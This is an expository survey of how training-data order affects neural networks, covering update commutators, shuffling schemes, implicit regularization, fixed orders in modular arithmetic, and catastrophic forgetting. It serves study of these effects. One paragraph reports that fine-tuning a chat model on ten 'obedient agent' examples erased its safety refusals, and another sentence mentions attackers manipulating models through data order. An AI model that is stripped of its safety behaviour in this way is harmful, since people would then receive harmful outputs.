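A few tokens accounted for much of the effect. On three models, Sweeney compared the 20 highest-scoring tokens with those obtained from the actual weight difference or from fresh minibatches. 82–99% of the tokens matched, compared with 35–49% for random changes of the same size. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3-4B, lowering the weight of ten high-scoring tokens removed a median of 32% of the measured difference between the two orders. Doing the same to tokens of similar frequency but near-zero scores had almost no effect.

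The order of the two training steps can also be inferred from the trained weights. Sweeney compared two models trained with one step on each data source, in opposite orders. Projecting the difference between their weights onto the commutator correctly matched each model to its order in 92% of cases. This method requires both models and knowledge of the two data sources, and the signal fades with further training.

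### A test in bilingual pretraining

Rukhovich and colleagues tested their theory over much longer stretches by training a small GPT-2 language model on English and Russian text. The baseline run drew half its data from each language throughout. At four points between steps 2,000 and 20,000, they started separate runs from the baseline that favoured one language for 4,000 steps and then the other for 4,000. Each of these runs used as much English and as much Russian as the baseline.

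The order changed the losses even though the totals stayed fixed. A model generally did better on the language whose share rose at the end and worse on the other. Large shifts early in training hurt performance. Later in training, branches that did better in one language did worse in the other.

The commutator correctly predicted the direction of the change in both languages at three of the four starting points. At the other, it got the direction wrong for English, and the sizes it predicted were noisy at all four. The measured direction was the same at every starting point, so a simple rule that the gain goes to the language favoured last would have done at least as well here. The experiment is good evidence that order matters over thousands of steps, but weaker evidence that the commutator is needed to predict the effect of order.

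The researchers repeated the test with 90% English and 10% Russian. Moving a few percentage points of Russian text earlier or later changed the Russian loss by 0.014 to 0.039, while the English loss changed by less than 0.004. In this case, the order of the data partly made up for the scarcity of Russian text, and the researchers conclude that the rarer language should get a larger share at the end of training.

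### Longer runs and optimizers with memory

The derivation covers only two small steps from one starting point. In the one-weight example, twenty steps on A followed by twenty on B end at 0.886, and the opposite order ends at 0.114, a difference of 0.77. Multiplying the two-step result by the number of steps on A and the number on B would give $20^2 \times 0.01 = 4$, which has the right sign but is far too large. In a real network the Hessians also change during training, so the sign can change too.

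Sweeney measured the loss of accuracy in Llama-3.2-1B, with 1,020 trials at each length. He computed the prediction once, at the starting weights, and compared it with training by plain gradient descent and by AdamW, a common optimizer for language models.

| Steps on each domain | Correct with gradient descent | Correct with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.0% | Not reported |
| 5 | 94.3% | 47.7% |
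| 10 | 89.4% | 51.3% |
| 20 | 81.5% | 57.1% |
| 50 | 65.3% | 46.7% |

The prediction is of little use under AdamW, since guessing would be right half the time. Even with plain gradient descent, its usefulness depends on the state of the network. Kwapong trained classifiers on one task and then another for several hundred steps, and compared the size of the commutator early in the second task with the final effect of order on the first task's loss. The rank correlation was between 0.68 and 0.83 in networks that had learned the first task well. In a network that had reached 78% accuracy, it was only 0.03 or 0.29, depending on the set-up. The first task's loss still had a steep slope in that network, and the commutator's size doesn't measure the effect of moving along that slope.

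AdamW breaks the derivation in a more basic way, because it stores information about past gradients. Momentum alone is enough to show the problem. With a momentum buffer $m$ and a decay rate $\beta$, the update is

$$m_k = \beta m_{k-1} + (1-\beta) g_k, \qquad w_k = w_{k-1} - \eta m_k.$$

If the gradients stay nearly constant over $K$ steps, the gradient from step $r$ contributes to the final weights with a factor of $1 - \beta^{K-r+1}$. With $\beta = 0.9$ and two steps, the factor is 0.19 for the earlier gradient and 0.10 for the later one, so the terms in $\eta$ no longer cancel when A and B swap places.

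In the one-weight case with momentum and an initially empty buffer, the weight ends at 0.4956 after A then B, and at 0.5044 after B then A. The first example affects the weight more after these two steps, whereas the second did without momentum. Most of the second example's gradient is still in the buffer, and further steps would apply it.

In *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, Sweeney (2026) measured how the effect of data order grows with the learning rate $\eta$ in Pythia-1B, another language model. The effect grew as $\eta^{1.99}$ with plain gradient descent and $\eta^{1.00}$ with momentum, close to the theoretical exponents of 2 and 1. With AdamW, the exponent was also close to 1. At small learning rates, an effect proportional to $\eta$ can easily outweigh one proportional to $\eta^2$, so a prediction based on the commutator alone may miss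 the larger part of the effect.

The extra effect is large enough to distort comparisons between datasets. Sweeney trained Llama-3.2-1B on two mixtures of mathematics and code for 512 AdamW steps, using 25 different shuffles of each. At the highest learning rate, the sign of the difference between the mixtures changed in 44% of comparisons using one shuffle of each. Averaging over several shuffles makes such comparisons more reliable.

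## What shuffling removes and what a fixed order can do

Over a whole training run, data order has the combined effect of many small swaps, whose individual effects can cancel or build up depending on how the order changes between epochs.

### Four ways to arrange the data

Sampling with replacement draws each minibatch independently from the whole dataset. With one example per minibatch, 1,000 draws from 1,000 examples miss about 37% of them. Random reshuffling covers every example in a new random order each epoch. Shuffling once also covers every example, but repeats the same random order each epoch. Training can also use the data in their stored order, which may be sorted, for example by label.

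To compare these schemes, suppose 500 examples each push a weight up by one unit and another 500 push it down by one. The pushes should cancel, but the running total can stray far from zero before they do.

| Scheme | Furthest from zero during the epoch | Distance from zero at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted, all upward pushes first | 500 | 0 |
| Sampling with replacement | About 39 on average | About 25 on average |
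| Random order, new or reused | About 27 on average | 0 |
| Alternating up and down | 1 | 0 |

In a real network the pushes depend on the current weights, so when the weights drift far in one direction, the later gradients change and the pushes no longer cancel exactly. Sorted data can therefore slow training badly. *Towards a Unified Architecture for in-RDBMS Analytics* (2012) compared grouping data by label, shuffling once and reshuffling every epoch for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Reshuffling needed the fewest epochs, while data grouped by label took over 1,000 to reach the same loss. Shuffling once needed some more epochs than reshuffling but finished several times sooner, because shuffling the database took nearly five times as long as computing an epoch's gradients.

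The differences are smaller when the stored order has no strong pattern. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, *A Unified Convergence Analysis for Shuffling-Type Gradient Methods* (2020) found that reshuffling, shuffling once and keeping the stored order gave comparable results early in training, and that reshuffling worked well towards the end. *Learning to Shuffle* (2026) found that shuffling schemes became nearly indistinguishable at very small learning rates, as expected if the effect of order scales with the square of the learning rate.

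Practitioners preferred reshuffling to sampling with replacement long before theory fully supported the choice. Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling Dominates Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that its guarantee is never worse when every example's loss is convex and smooth. Up to constant factors, the expected loss above the minimum is at most

$$\frac{D^2}{\eta nK} + \eta\sigma^2 \quad\text{with replacement},\qquad \frac{D^2}{\eta nK} + \min\{1,\ \eta n\beta\}\,\eta\sigma^2 \quad\text{with reshuffling}.$$

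Here $n$ is the number of examples, $K$ the number of epochs, $D$ the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the examples' gradients at the best weights. The constant $\beta$ limits how fast any example's gradient can change. The bound for reshuffling is strictly better when the learning rate $\eta$ is below $1/(n\beta)$. Earlier proofs covered only learning rates below roughly that value, which is 0.00002 for 50,000 examples and $\beta = 1$. Liu's proof allows rates up to $1/(6\beta)$ and any number of epochs. It compares upper bounds, so reshuffling can still do worse in an individual run, and it assumes convex losses, which neural networks don't have.

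### What remains after averaging over orders

*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) works out the average effect of a shuffled epoch. It uses backward error analysis, a method for finding a slightly different loss whose smooth downhill path passes through the points that the actual training steps reach.

Let an epoch have $M$ minibatches, and let $g_k$ and $H_k$ be the gradient and Hessian of minibatch $k$ at the starting weights $w_0$. Extending the two-step calculation to a whole epoch gives

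$$w_M = w_0 - \eta\sum_{k=1}^{M} g_k + \eta^2\sum_{j<k} H_k g_j + O(\eta^3),$$

where $j<k$ means that minibatch $j$ comes before minibatch $k$. The first sum is the same in every order and equals $M\nabla L$. To first order, an epoch therefore has the same effect as one step along the full gradient with learning rate $M\eta$. Sampling with replacement lacks this property, because its first sum varies with the examples drawn.

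Order enters through the second sum. Each of its terms splits into two parts:

$$H_k g_j = \tfrac12\,(H_k g_j + H_j g_k) + \tfrac12\,(H_k g_j - H_j g_k).$$

The second part is half of the update commutator, and it changes sign if the two minibatches swap places. Each minibatch comes first in half of all orders, so this part averages to zero. The first part is the same either way and equals half the gradient of the dot product $g_j \cdot g_k$. Adding up all the pairs gives the average result of an epoch,

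$$\mathbb{E}[w_M] = w_0 - M\eta\nabla L + \frac{\eta^2}{4}\,\nabla\left(M^2\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2 - \sum_{k=1}^{M}\lVert g_k\rVert^2\right) + O(\eta^3).$$

A path of infinitely small steps down the original loss would already contain the term with $M^2\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$. The remaining term moves the weights towards places where the minibatch gradients are smaller. On average, then, a shuffled epoch follows the downhill path of a modified loss,

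$$\tilde L = L + \frac{\eta}{4M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\lVert g_k\rVert^2 = L + \frac{\eta}{4}\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2 + \frac{\eta}{4M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\lVert g_k - \nabla L\rVert^2.$$

The added terms penalize steep places and places where the minibatch gradients differ. Suppose there are two minibatches and two minima with the same loss. At one minimum both gradients are zero, while at the other they are 3 and $-3$ and cancel. With a learning rate of 0.1, the penalty is zero at the first minimum and 0.225 at the second. Shuffled training thus drifts towards solutions where each minibatch's gradient is small. Descent on the full gradient has only the steepness penalty, which is zero at both minima. If a network fits every training example perfectly, all the minibatch gradients vanish, so the penalty is zero at all such solutions, though it can still affect the path that leads to them.

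To test whether the penalty helps, Smith and colleagues added it explicitly to the loss of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 at a small learning rate. Test accuracy rose, and the best penalty coefficient was the same as the best learning rate for ordinary training, as the formula implies. They also split each step into 16 smaller steps on the same minibatch, which weakens the implicit penalty. The best test accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.8%, despite 16 times as many updates.

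The formula describes an average over orders, but a single run also contains an order-specific part. Reversing the order in every second epoch can remove most of this part. In the one-weight example of the previous section, the final weights after the sequences A, B, A, B and B, A, B, A differ by 0.0181, while those after A, B, B, A and B, A, A, B differ by only 0.0019.

### When the steps are larger

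The derivation assumes that $M\eta$ is small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (Beneventano, 2023) lists common training set-ups with values of $M\eta$ between 0.004 and 470. Beneventano's analysis allows large curvature and requires only that the gradient multiplied by $M\eta$ be small, which is most plausible late in training.

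In directions where the loss curves strongly, the average path under sampling without replacement resembles the one under sampling with replacement. In nearly flat directions, sampling without replacement adds a drift towards weights where the gradients vary less between examples. The drift arises because the minibatches in an epoch don't overlap, so each one affects what the others can contain. Shuffling only once produces the same drift when averaged over the possible initial shuffles.

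In one experiment, a small network started from a poor minimum where full-gradient descent had stopped. Training escaped to a global minimum whether sampling was done with or without replacement, but it escaped sooner and oscillated less without replacement. The drift may therefore affect the path and speed of training more than the minimum it reaches, which Beneventano's theorem doesn't identify.

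Even in linear regression, however, reshuffling can change the weights that training converges to. *Error dynamics of mini-batch gradient descent with random reshuffling* (Lok, Sonthalia and Rebrova, 2024) derives exact formulas for the average weights under reshuffling. These weights can converge to a limit that depends on the learning rate, which doesn't happen with full-gradient descent or sampling with replacement.

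### Orders that balance the gradients

In the table of upward and downward pushes, the alternating order did much better than a random one. *GraB* (Lu, Guo and De Sa, 2022) turned this idea into an algorithm for real gradients. GraB, short for gradient balancing, subtracts the mean from the gradients and looks for an order that keeps their running sum close to zero throughout the epoch. The weights then stay closer to the path they would follow under the full gradient.

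Finding the best order would require storing and comparing all the gradients. GraB instead improves the order a little in each epoch:

1. It subtracts the previous epoch's mean gradient from each new gradient. The current mean isn't available until the epoch ends.
2. It gives the result a plus or minus sign, chosen to keep the signed running sum small.
3. For the next epoch, it puts the examples with a plus sign first, in their existing order, and those with a minus sign last, in reverse order.

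Repeating these steps also reduces the unsigned running sum. For smooth losses, convex or not, Lu and colleagues proved a faster convergence rate than the one known for reshuffling. The bounds differ by a factor of $n^{1/3}$, or ten for 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. GraB also outperformed reshuffling in training and validation on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and two sets of language tasks. These experiments measured performance, not which features the networks had learned.

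### A fixed order in modular arithmetic

GraB keeps the order-specific effects small, whereas repeating one order can make them accumulate. If the order has an effect of similar size in every epoch, the total after 500 epochs is about 22 times the effect of one epoch (the square root of 500) when the directions are unrelated across epochs, and about 500 times when the direction stays the same.

Jordan LeDoux's *The Order Is The Message* tested whether such a build-up could determine what a network learns. The task was addition modulo 9,973, where sums wrap around to zero at 9,973, so 9,000 + 2,000 gives 1,027. The training set had 300,000 pairs of numbers, about 0.3% of all possible pairs, and the test set had a million others. All four main runs trained a small transformer from the same starting weights, using AdamW and batches of 256. Each run used every training pair once per epoch and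 stopped at 99.5% test accuracy or after 5,000 epochs.

| Order | Arrangement of the pairs $(a, b)$ | Test accuracy | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stride | By the remainder when $a$ is divided by 99, then by $a$; the same every epoch | 99.5% | 487 |
| Fixed random | One random order; the same every epoch | 99.5% | 659 |
| Reshuffled | A new random order every epoch | 0.30% | 5,000 |
| Sorted by answer | By the correct sum; the same every epoch | 0.01% | 5,000 |

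Random guessing would score 0.01%. The reshuffled network memorized its training pairs but could not generalize from them. The network trained on pairs sorted by answer failed even on the training set. Each of its batches covered only eight or nine neighbouring answers, and the next batch covered entirely different ones, so successive updates worked against each other.

The two successful networks developed Fourier features, which place each number on a circle. For a frequency $F$, the features of the number $a$ are

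$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi F a}{9973}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \sin\left(\frac{2\pi F a}{9973}\right).$$

As $a$ runs from 0 to 9,972, its position goes around the circle $F$ times. Adding two numbers corresponds to adding their angles, and sums that differ by 9,973 land on the same point, as modular addition requires. A single frequency represents the numbers too coarsely to pick out the right answer among 9,973, so the network needs several.

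In the stride run, frequency 101 was the strongest in the input weights by epoch 3. Frequencies 202, 404 and 808, each double the one before, became prominent at epochs 21, 39 and 61. The number 101 comes from the order of the data, since no single training pair contains any information about the stride. Successive values of $a$ in the stride order usually differ by 99, and 9,973 divided by 99 is about 101. At frequency 101, a step of 99 is therefore a full turn plus less than a degree, so the numbers in a batch have almost the same position on that frequency's circle.

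The stride runs are the study's strongest evidence that order can select a feature. Frequency 101 was the strongest in all six runs with different random seeds, including one that stalled at 20–25% accuracy. Changing the stride to 50 or 150 changed the strongest frequency to 199 or 66, respectively, as the same division predicts. In the fixed random run, frequency 2,205 was strongest at first, but frequency 3,234 later overtook it. The reshuffled network's weights showed almost no concentration on particular frequencies.

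### Measuring the effect of order on the gradient

LeDoux also estimated how much of the gradient depended on order. At selected epochs, the procedure saved the weights and recorded the average gradient $g$ over the actual epoch. It then ran three separately shuffled epochs from the saved weights and averaged their gradients to get a direction of unit length, $\hat u$. The content component is the part of $g$ along this direction, and the ordering component is the rest:

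$$g_{\text{content}} = (\hat u \cdot g)\,\hat u, \qquad g_{\text{order}} = g - g_{\text{content}}.$$

The two components are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to that of $g$. The ordering component made up 83% of the squared length in the stride run, 84% with the fixed random order, 87% with reshuffling and 89% with the pairs sorted by answer. The paper's headline figure of about 85% is therefore a share of the squared length, although its summary calls it a share of the length.

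The ordering component's share was highest in the two runs that failed, so a large share doesn't imply useful learning. In the reshuffled run, the actual epoch was itself a random shuffle, so the 87% measures how much shuffled epochs differed from one another. Shuffled epochs would hardly differ in the small-step setting of Smith and colleagues, so this training was well outside that setting. Sweeney points out that order can account for a large share of each gradient and still have little effect on the final weights.

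### What the experiment isolates

Because every run used the same examples equally often, differences in the composition of the training data can't explain the results. But changing the order of the examples also changed which of them shared a batch. A fixed order repeats both the batches and their sequence, and LeDoux treats the two as one factor. Shuffling the sequence while keeping the batches fixed would help separate them. The evidence that training fails under reshuffling also comes from a single run, whereas the fixed random order succeeded with all six seeds.

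The success of the fixed random order is harder to explain than the stride's, since nobody designed that order to suit the task. LeDoux argues that any order of the numbers from 0 to 9,972 contains some accidental periodic patterns, and that in modular addition every such pattern corresponds to a usable Fourier feature. Repeating the order then strengthens the same patterns in every epoch. This is plausible, but LeDoux's theory did not predict that a random order would do about as well as the stride. The argument also depends on the circular structure of modular addition, which has no obvious counterpart in a task like recognizing a dog.

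A fixed order helped much less when training data were plentiful. With a modulus of 97 and about a quarter of all pairs in the training set, networks learned the task under reshuffling too. Averaged over five seeds, the fixed random order needed 230 epochs and reshuffling needed 253. When weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, was reduced to a tenth of its value, the fixed random order needed 1,206 epochs and reshuffling needed 1,776.

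No one has shown that a chosen order can give a network a particular feature of natural images or language, as the stride did in modular arithmetic. In the CIFAR-10 and logistic-regression comparisons, repeating one order gave no large advantage over reshuffling. Order can still affect training in other ways. GraB improves training on photographs and text, but it chooses its orders from measured gradients and keeps revising them. An attacker can also damage or manipulate a model by changing only the order of its training examples.

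## Forgetting when data arrive in blocks

Blocked training shows a network all of one task before the next, while interleaved training mixes the tasks throughout. After blocked training, a network often does badly on the first task, even if it had mastered that task earlier. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference. Most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) lists reports of it in image classifiers, in networks that learn by trial and error and in large language models.

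### How a second task overwrites the first

A network can forget even when it has enough weights for both tasks. Take a linear network with two weights, both starting at zero, whose output is the dot product $w \cdot x$. Task A has the single input $(1, 0)$ with target 1. Task B has the single input $(\cos\varphi, \sin\varphi)$ with target 0, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two inputs.

With squared error, the gradient on an example is always a multiple of its input. Training on A therefore moves the weights only along $(1, 0)$ and ends at $(1, 0)$. The output for B's input is now $\cos\varphi$ instead of 0. Training on B then moves the weights along B's input until that error is gone:

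$$w_{AB} = (1, 0) - \cos\varphi\,(\cos\varphi, \sin\varphi) = (\sin^2\varphi,\; -\sin\varphi\cos\varphi).$$

The prediction on A has fallen from 1 to $\sin^2\varphi$, which is 0.25 at an angle of 30 degrees. At 90 degrees the inputs don't overlap, so the prediction stays at 1.

The weights $(1, -\cot\varphi)$ fit both tasks exactly at any angle between 0 and 180 degrees, and interleaved training converges to them. Each further round of training on A and then B multiplies the error on A by $\cos^2\varphi$. At 30 degrees, the error is 0.75 after one round and 0.06 after ten.

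Training on B shifts the prediction on A by the overlap between the inputs multiplied by the error on B when its block begins. Both equal $\cos\varphi$ here. If B's target were 1 instead of 0, the prediction on A would overshoot its target by $\cos\varphi\,(1-\cos\varphi)$. This overshoot is zero when the inputs are identical, because the network already predicts B correctly, and at 90 degrees, because the inputs don't overlap. It is largest at 60 degrees, where it reaches 0.25.

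Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, derived a similar rule for a network whose features $g_\mu$ stay fixed while its final layer learns the second task. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the output for an old example $x$ by

$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta \sum_{x'} \Theta(x, x')\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')}, \qquad \Theta(x, x') = \sum_\mu g_\mu(x)\,g_\mu(x'),$$

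where the first sum runs over the new task's examples $x'$. The overlap $\Theta$ depends on the features and not on the raw images, so the first task influences how much a later task will damage it. The researchers tested the role of similarity by blending images and labels from a new task with those of the old one in varying proportions. Forgetting was worst for blends of intermediate similarity.

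### Lost features and lost readouts

A network can fail at an old task because its representation has lost the necessary features or because its final layer no longer uses them correctly. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) describes an extreme case in which later training only rearranges the units that feed into the final layer. Accuracy on the old task would collapse, although the representation would still hold the same information.

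Davari and colleagues separate the two kinds of loss by training a new linear probe on the old task's data. They define representation forgetting as the drop in the probe's accuracy after the network trains on later tasks. In one experiment, they split CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into ten tasks of ten classes. The network learned the tasks one after another, with a separate output layer for each.

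| Accuracy on the first task | Standard network | Network four times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| Just after learning it | 82.2% | 83.3% |
| After all ten tasks, original output layer | 20.8% | 21.2% |
| After all ten tasks, new linear probe | 64.8% | 70.5% |

A new readout thus recovered 44 of the 61 percentage points that the standard network had lost. The wider network kept more usable features, but its accuracy with the original output layer did not show this benefit. Ramasesh and colleagues, who measured ordinary accuracy, had found that width made little difference to forgetting.

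Forgetting was concentrated in the layers near the output. Ramasesh and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes each and found that later layers changed much more than early ones during the second task. In a ResNet, accuracy on the first task fell from 77.1% to 59.2%. But a linear classifier trained on the network's internal activity still reached 75.9%, compared with 42.0% for one trained on the activity of an untrained network. The classifier relied more on the early layers after the second task than before it. In a similar test by Davari and colleagues, the accuracy of classifiers trained on each block of layers changed by less than 1.3 points in each of the first five blocks and fell by 5.7 points in the last.

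Probes can overstate how much a network remembers of an old task, because later tasks may teach features that are also useful for the old one. Davari and colleagues trained a network with a contrastive loss, which pulls together the representations of images from the same class. Probe accuracy on the first task dropped and then rose during later tasks, although the network never saw the first task's images again. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) cites a related warning by van de Ven and colleagues that a successful probe doesn't by itself show that meaningful knowledge of the task remains.

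### Hidden facts in language models

Facts about invented people give a cleaner test of forgetting, since a model can't work out a fictional person's birthday from general features. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on statements about 100,000 invented people and then taught it to answer questions about them. Next they trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

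To test whether the model had lost the facts, the researchers retrained saved versions of it on half of the old questions for one epoch and tested them on the other half. Versions saved during those 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the version saved at the end of the new task scored 96%. Since the retraining data didn't contain the tested facts, the model must have kept them. The researchers call this spurious forgetting, in which a model loses the ability to apply its knowledge to a task but keeps the knowledge.

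The same study found that safety training can disappear and return in the same way. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that recast it as an obedient agent reduced its safety score on harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten examples of refusals restored the score to about 99%. In the experiment with invented people, freezing the model's bottom layers during later training raised accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%, while other methods that stored no old data reached at most 22%.

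Palit and colleagues found that old facts can return without retraining on the old task. They trained a small transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose hometowns, employers and other attributes came from separate lists. They then trained it only on new people whose attributes came from B's list. Recall of the facts about A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and later declined slowly. When the new attributes came from both lists, recall only declined slowly.

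The researchers explained the collapse with a small network that stores facts as pairs of keys and answers. Each key has a part $\mu$ common to all facts and a part $e_i$ of its own:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i.$$

The individual parts are random and nearly at right angles, so any two keys have an overlap of about $\alpha$. Training on $n$ new facts therefore moves the hidden activity $h_a$ of every old fact in nearly the same direction,

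$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_b (k_b\cdot k_a)\,\delta_b \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta,$$

where $\delta_b$ is the gradient of the loss on new fact $b$ with respect to its hidden activity, and $\bar\delta$ is the average over the new facts. As in the two-weight example, the effect on old knowledge is an overlap multiplied by an error. At first the model spreads its guesses for the new people over both lists, so the errors share a direction and push all the activity towards B's list. The model then gives answers from B's list to questions about A, although what distinguishes the facts about A from each other is largely intact.

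Recovery depends on normalization, a standard operation that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, the part of the activity that identifies an individual fact gets smaller as the common shift grows. This helps while the individual parts for the new people still produce wrong answers. Once the model has learned the right answers, the shift interferes with them, and gradient descent shrinks it again. Without normalization, the small network never recovered the old facts. Changes specific to each fact accumulate throughout and cause the slow final decline.

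In the transformer, subtracting the average change in the outputs for the old facts removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text. When trained on invented people with random attributes, it lost and then regained many facts it had known, but when trained on real products and their manufacturers, it didn't regain the lost facts, even once it had learned every new fact. Removing the strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the lost facts in that case too.

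The researchers argue that the shift persists with real products because the type of product hints at the type of manufacturer, which keeps the shift useful. This explanation is less certain than the rest, since the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways and the test used only one pretrained model. Still, testing a model on old facts partway through training on new ones can greatly exaggerate how much it has permanently lost.

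### Forgetting in shuffled data

A minibatch is a very short block, and networks also forget individual examples during ordinary shuffled training. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018), Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues counted a forgetting event whenever a network misclassified a training example that it had classified correctly the last time it appeared. This count misses examples that were forgotten and relearned between appearances, so the true number may be higher.

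The network never forgot some examples after first learning them. In all five runs, this was true of the same 91.7% of handwritten digits but only 31.3% of the photographs in CIFAR-10. The number of times a network forgot each photograph had an average correlation of 0.89 between runs with different random seeds. Random weight changes of similar size seldom caused forgetting, so the forgetting came mostly from what the network was learning.

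The photographs that networks often forgot tended to look unusual for their class. Many were also learned late, but the correlation between the time of first learning and the number of forgetting events was only 0.56, so the implicit curriculum doesn't fully determine which examples a network will retain. When Toneva and colleagues gave 20% of the photographs random labels, the network forgot those photographs most often and learned none of them permanently on the first attempt.

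In another experiment, the researchers trained a network alternately on two random sets of 5,000 photographs, for 20 epochs at a time. Accuracy fell somewhat on whichever set was not being used for training, even though both came from the same distribution. They then put photographs that had never been forgotten in one set and photographs that had been forgotten at least once in the other. Training on the forgettable photographs reduced accuracy on the unforgettable ones only slightly, whereas training on the unforgettable ones caused severe forgetting of the others.

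A likely reason is that unusual photographs also contain the common features of their class, while typical photographs lack the unusual features. This would make many typical examples redundant. Consistent with this, Toneva and colleagues removed the 30% of CIFAR-10 with the fewest forgetting events without noticeably reducing test accuracy, whereas removing photographs at random lowered it quickly.

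### Recovery before a document returns

When a model trains repeatedly on documents in a fixed order, it can recover some of what it forgot about a document before seeing that document again. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) call this anticipatory recovery in *Reawakening knowledge*. They trained Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model, on 100 news articles, making five passes in the same order and taking ten gradient steps on each article before moving to the next.

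During the first pass, the loss on the first article rose steadily while the model trained on the other 99. During the second, it peaked around the 60th article and then fell. By the time the first article returned, the model had regained more than half of what it had forgotten in that pass. The researchers measure the effect with a recovery score,

$$R = \frac{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\text{after}}},$$

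where $\ell_{\text{after}}$ is the average loss on an article just after training on it, $\ell_{\max}$ is the highest loss it reaches before it returns, and $\ell_{\text{before}}$ is the loss just before it returns. If the loss climbs from 1 to 3 and then falls to 2, the score is 0.5.

The recovery disappeared when the researchers shuffled the other articles in every pass. It was much stronger in a model with 410 million parameters than in one with 160 million, and it also occurred in some image models. It occurred less strongly in models that started with random weights, so it doesn't require pretraining.

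The model was never trained on two articles together, so it had no direct way to learn which came next. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated training makes neighbouring articles more similar inside the model, so a training step on one also lowers the loss on the others. In support, they found that training on an article helped the one before it nearly as much as the one after it. A model that had learned the direction of the sequence would have improved more on the next article than on the previous one.

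A fixed order also gave a lower loss on the article about to be trained on. In Pythia-1B, this loss averaged 1.03 over the last four passes, compared with 1.51 under shuffling. The lower loss would be useful to a system that meets the same situations in a regular cycle. It is only weak evidence about generalization, because Yang and colleagues trained and tested on the same articles.

### Replay

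Replay reduces forgetting by mixing stored examples of old tasks into later training. In the two-weight example, regularly mixing any share of A into training on B eventually leads to the weights that fit both, and a smaller share only makes this slower. Real networks have to keep fitting many more examples, and the stored ones have to represent the rest.

In the CIFAR-100 experiment by Davari and colleagues, storing five images per class for replay raised final accuracy on the first task from 20.8% to 52.1%, and storing twenty raised it to 61.3%. Probe accuracy improved less, from 64.8% to 74.2% with five images and 76.0% with twenty. Replay therefore did more to keep the readout matched to the representation than to preserve the features. Replay requires access to old data, which privacy rules may forbid, and in this experiment it roughly doubled the computation per step.

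Sometimes using a few old examples only after training works about as well as replay. Davari and colleagues trained a network with the contrastive loss and no replay, then averaged the representations of five images per class. Assigning new images to the class with the nearest average gave 48.0% accuracy on the first task, close to the result for replay with the same number of images.

Another approach, elastic weight consolidation, penalizes changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks. Ramasesh and colleagues found that both this method and replay work mainly by stabilizing the later layers. The penalty can hold back new learning. When Davari and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet and then on indoor scenes, a strong penalty preserved ImageNet performance best but reduced accuracy on the scenes to 42.1%, compared with 56.9% without the penalty.

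### Blocked and interleaved mathematics

Interleaving has an advantage over blocks because it reduces forgetting, but the size of that advantage depends on the tasks. In language-model pretraining, *Beyond Repetition* (2025) compared training on a random mixture of simplified and human-written text with training on one kind and then the other. After fine-tuning, models with 124 million parameters that started with the simplified text scored 0.1 to 0.4 points higher than those trained on the mixture. At 256 million parameters, the benefits of ordering shrank or reversed. Both phases used general English text, so the second probably overwrote little of what the model learned in the first.

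Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Free-Recipe Limit*, made a much larger comparison, with 761 fine-tuning runs on 12 pretrained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The skills were topics in competition mathematics, such as algebra and geometry. For each pair of skills, they trained models on one skill and then the other, in both orders, and on a shuffled mixture of the two. The main comparison used Qwen2.5-7B, six pairs of skills and three random seeds, with 622 problems per skill in every arrangement.

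| Skill scored | Average advantage of interleaving | Comparisons it won |
|---|---|---|
| First skill in blocked training | 0.0428 | 17 of 18 |
| Second skill in blocked training | 0.0132 | 14 of 18 |
| Sum of both accuracies | 0.0483 | 17 of 18 |

The total advantage is 4.8 percentage points across two skills, or about 2.4 points per skill. Most of it comes from forgetting the first skill, which accounts for 76% of the sum of the two separate advantages. A study that tested only the most recently trained skill would have missed most of the difference. Doubling the number of training problems for a single skill raised accuracy on that skill by 4.6 points, about twice the per-skill advantage.

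Chen and colleagues didn't test blocked training with replay, so their result doesn't show whether full interleaving helps more than occasionally returning to the first skill.

### When the blocks disagree

The two skills in the mathematics comparison used the same answer format. Chen and colleagues also randomly split one set of problems into two halves that required different formats. In one version, the first half gave answers as numerals and the second gave them as words, so each half's answers were correct in its own format.

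Total accuracy differed by only 0.0016 between interleaved and blocked training. But blocked training changed the share of correct answers that used the last-trained convention by 27 percentage points relative to interleaving. When both halves used numerals, the corresponding change was only half a point. Stating the required convention in the input during training also removed the effect.

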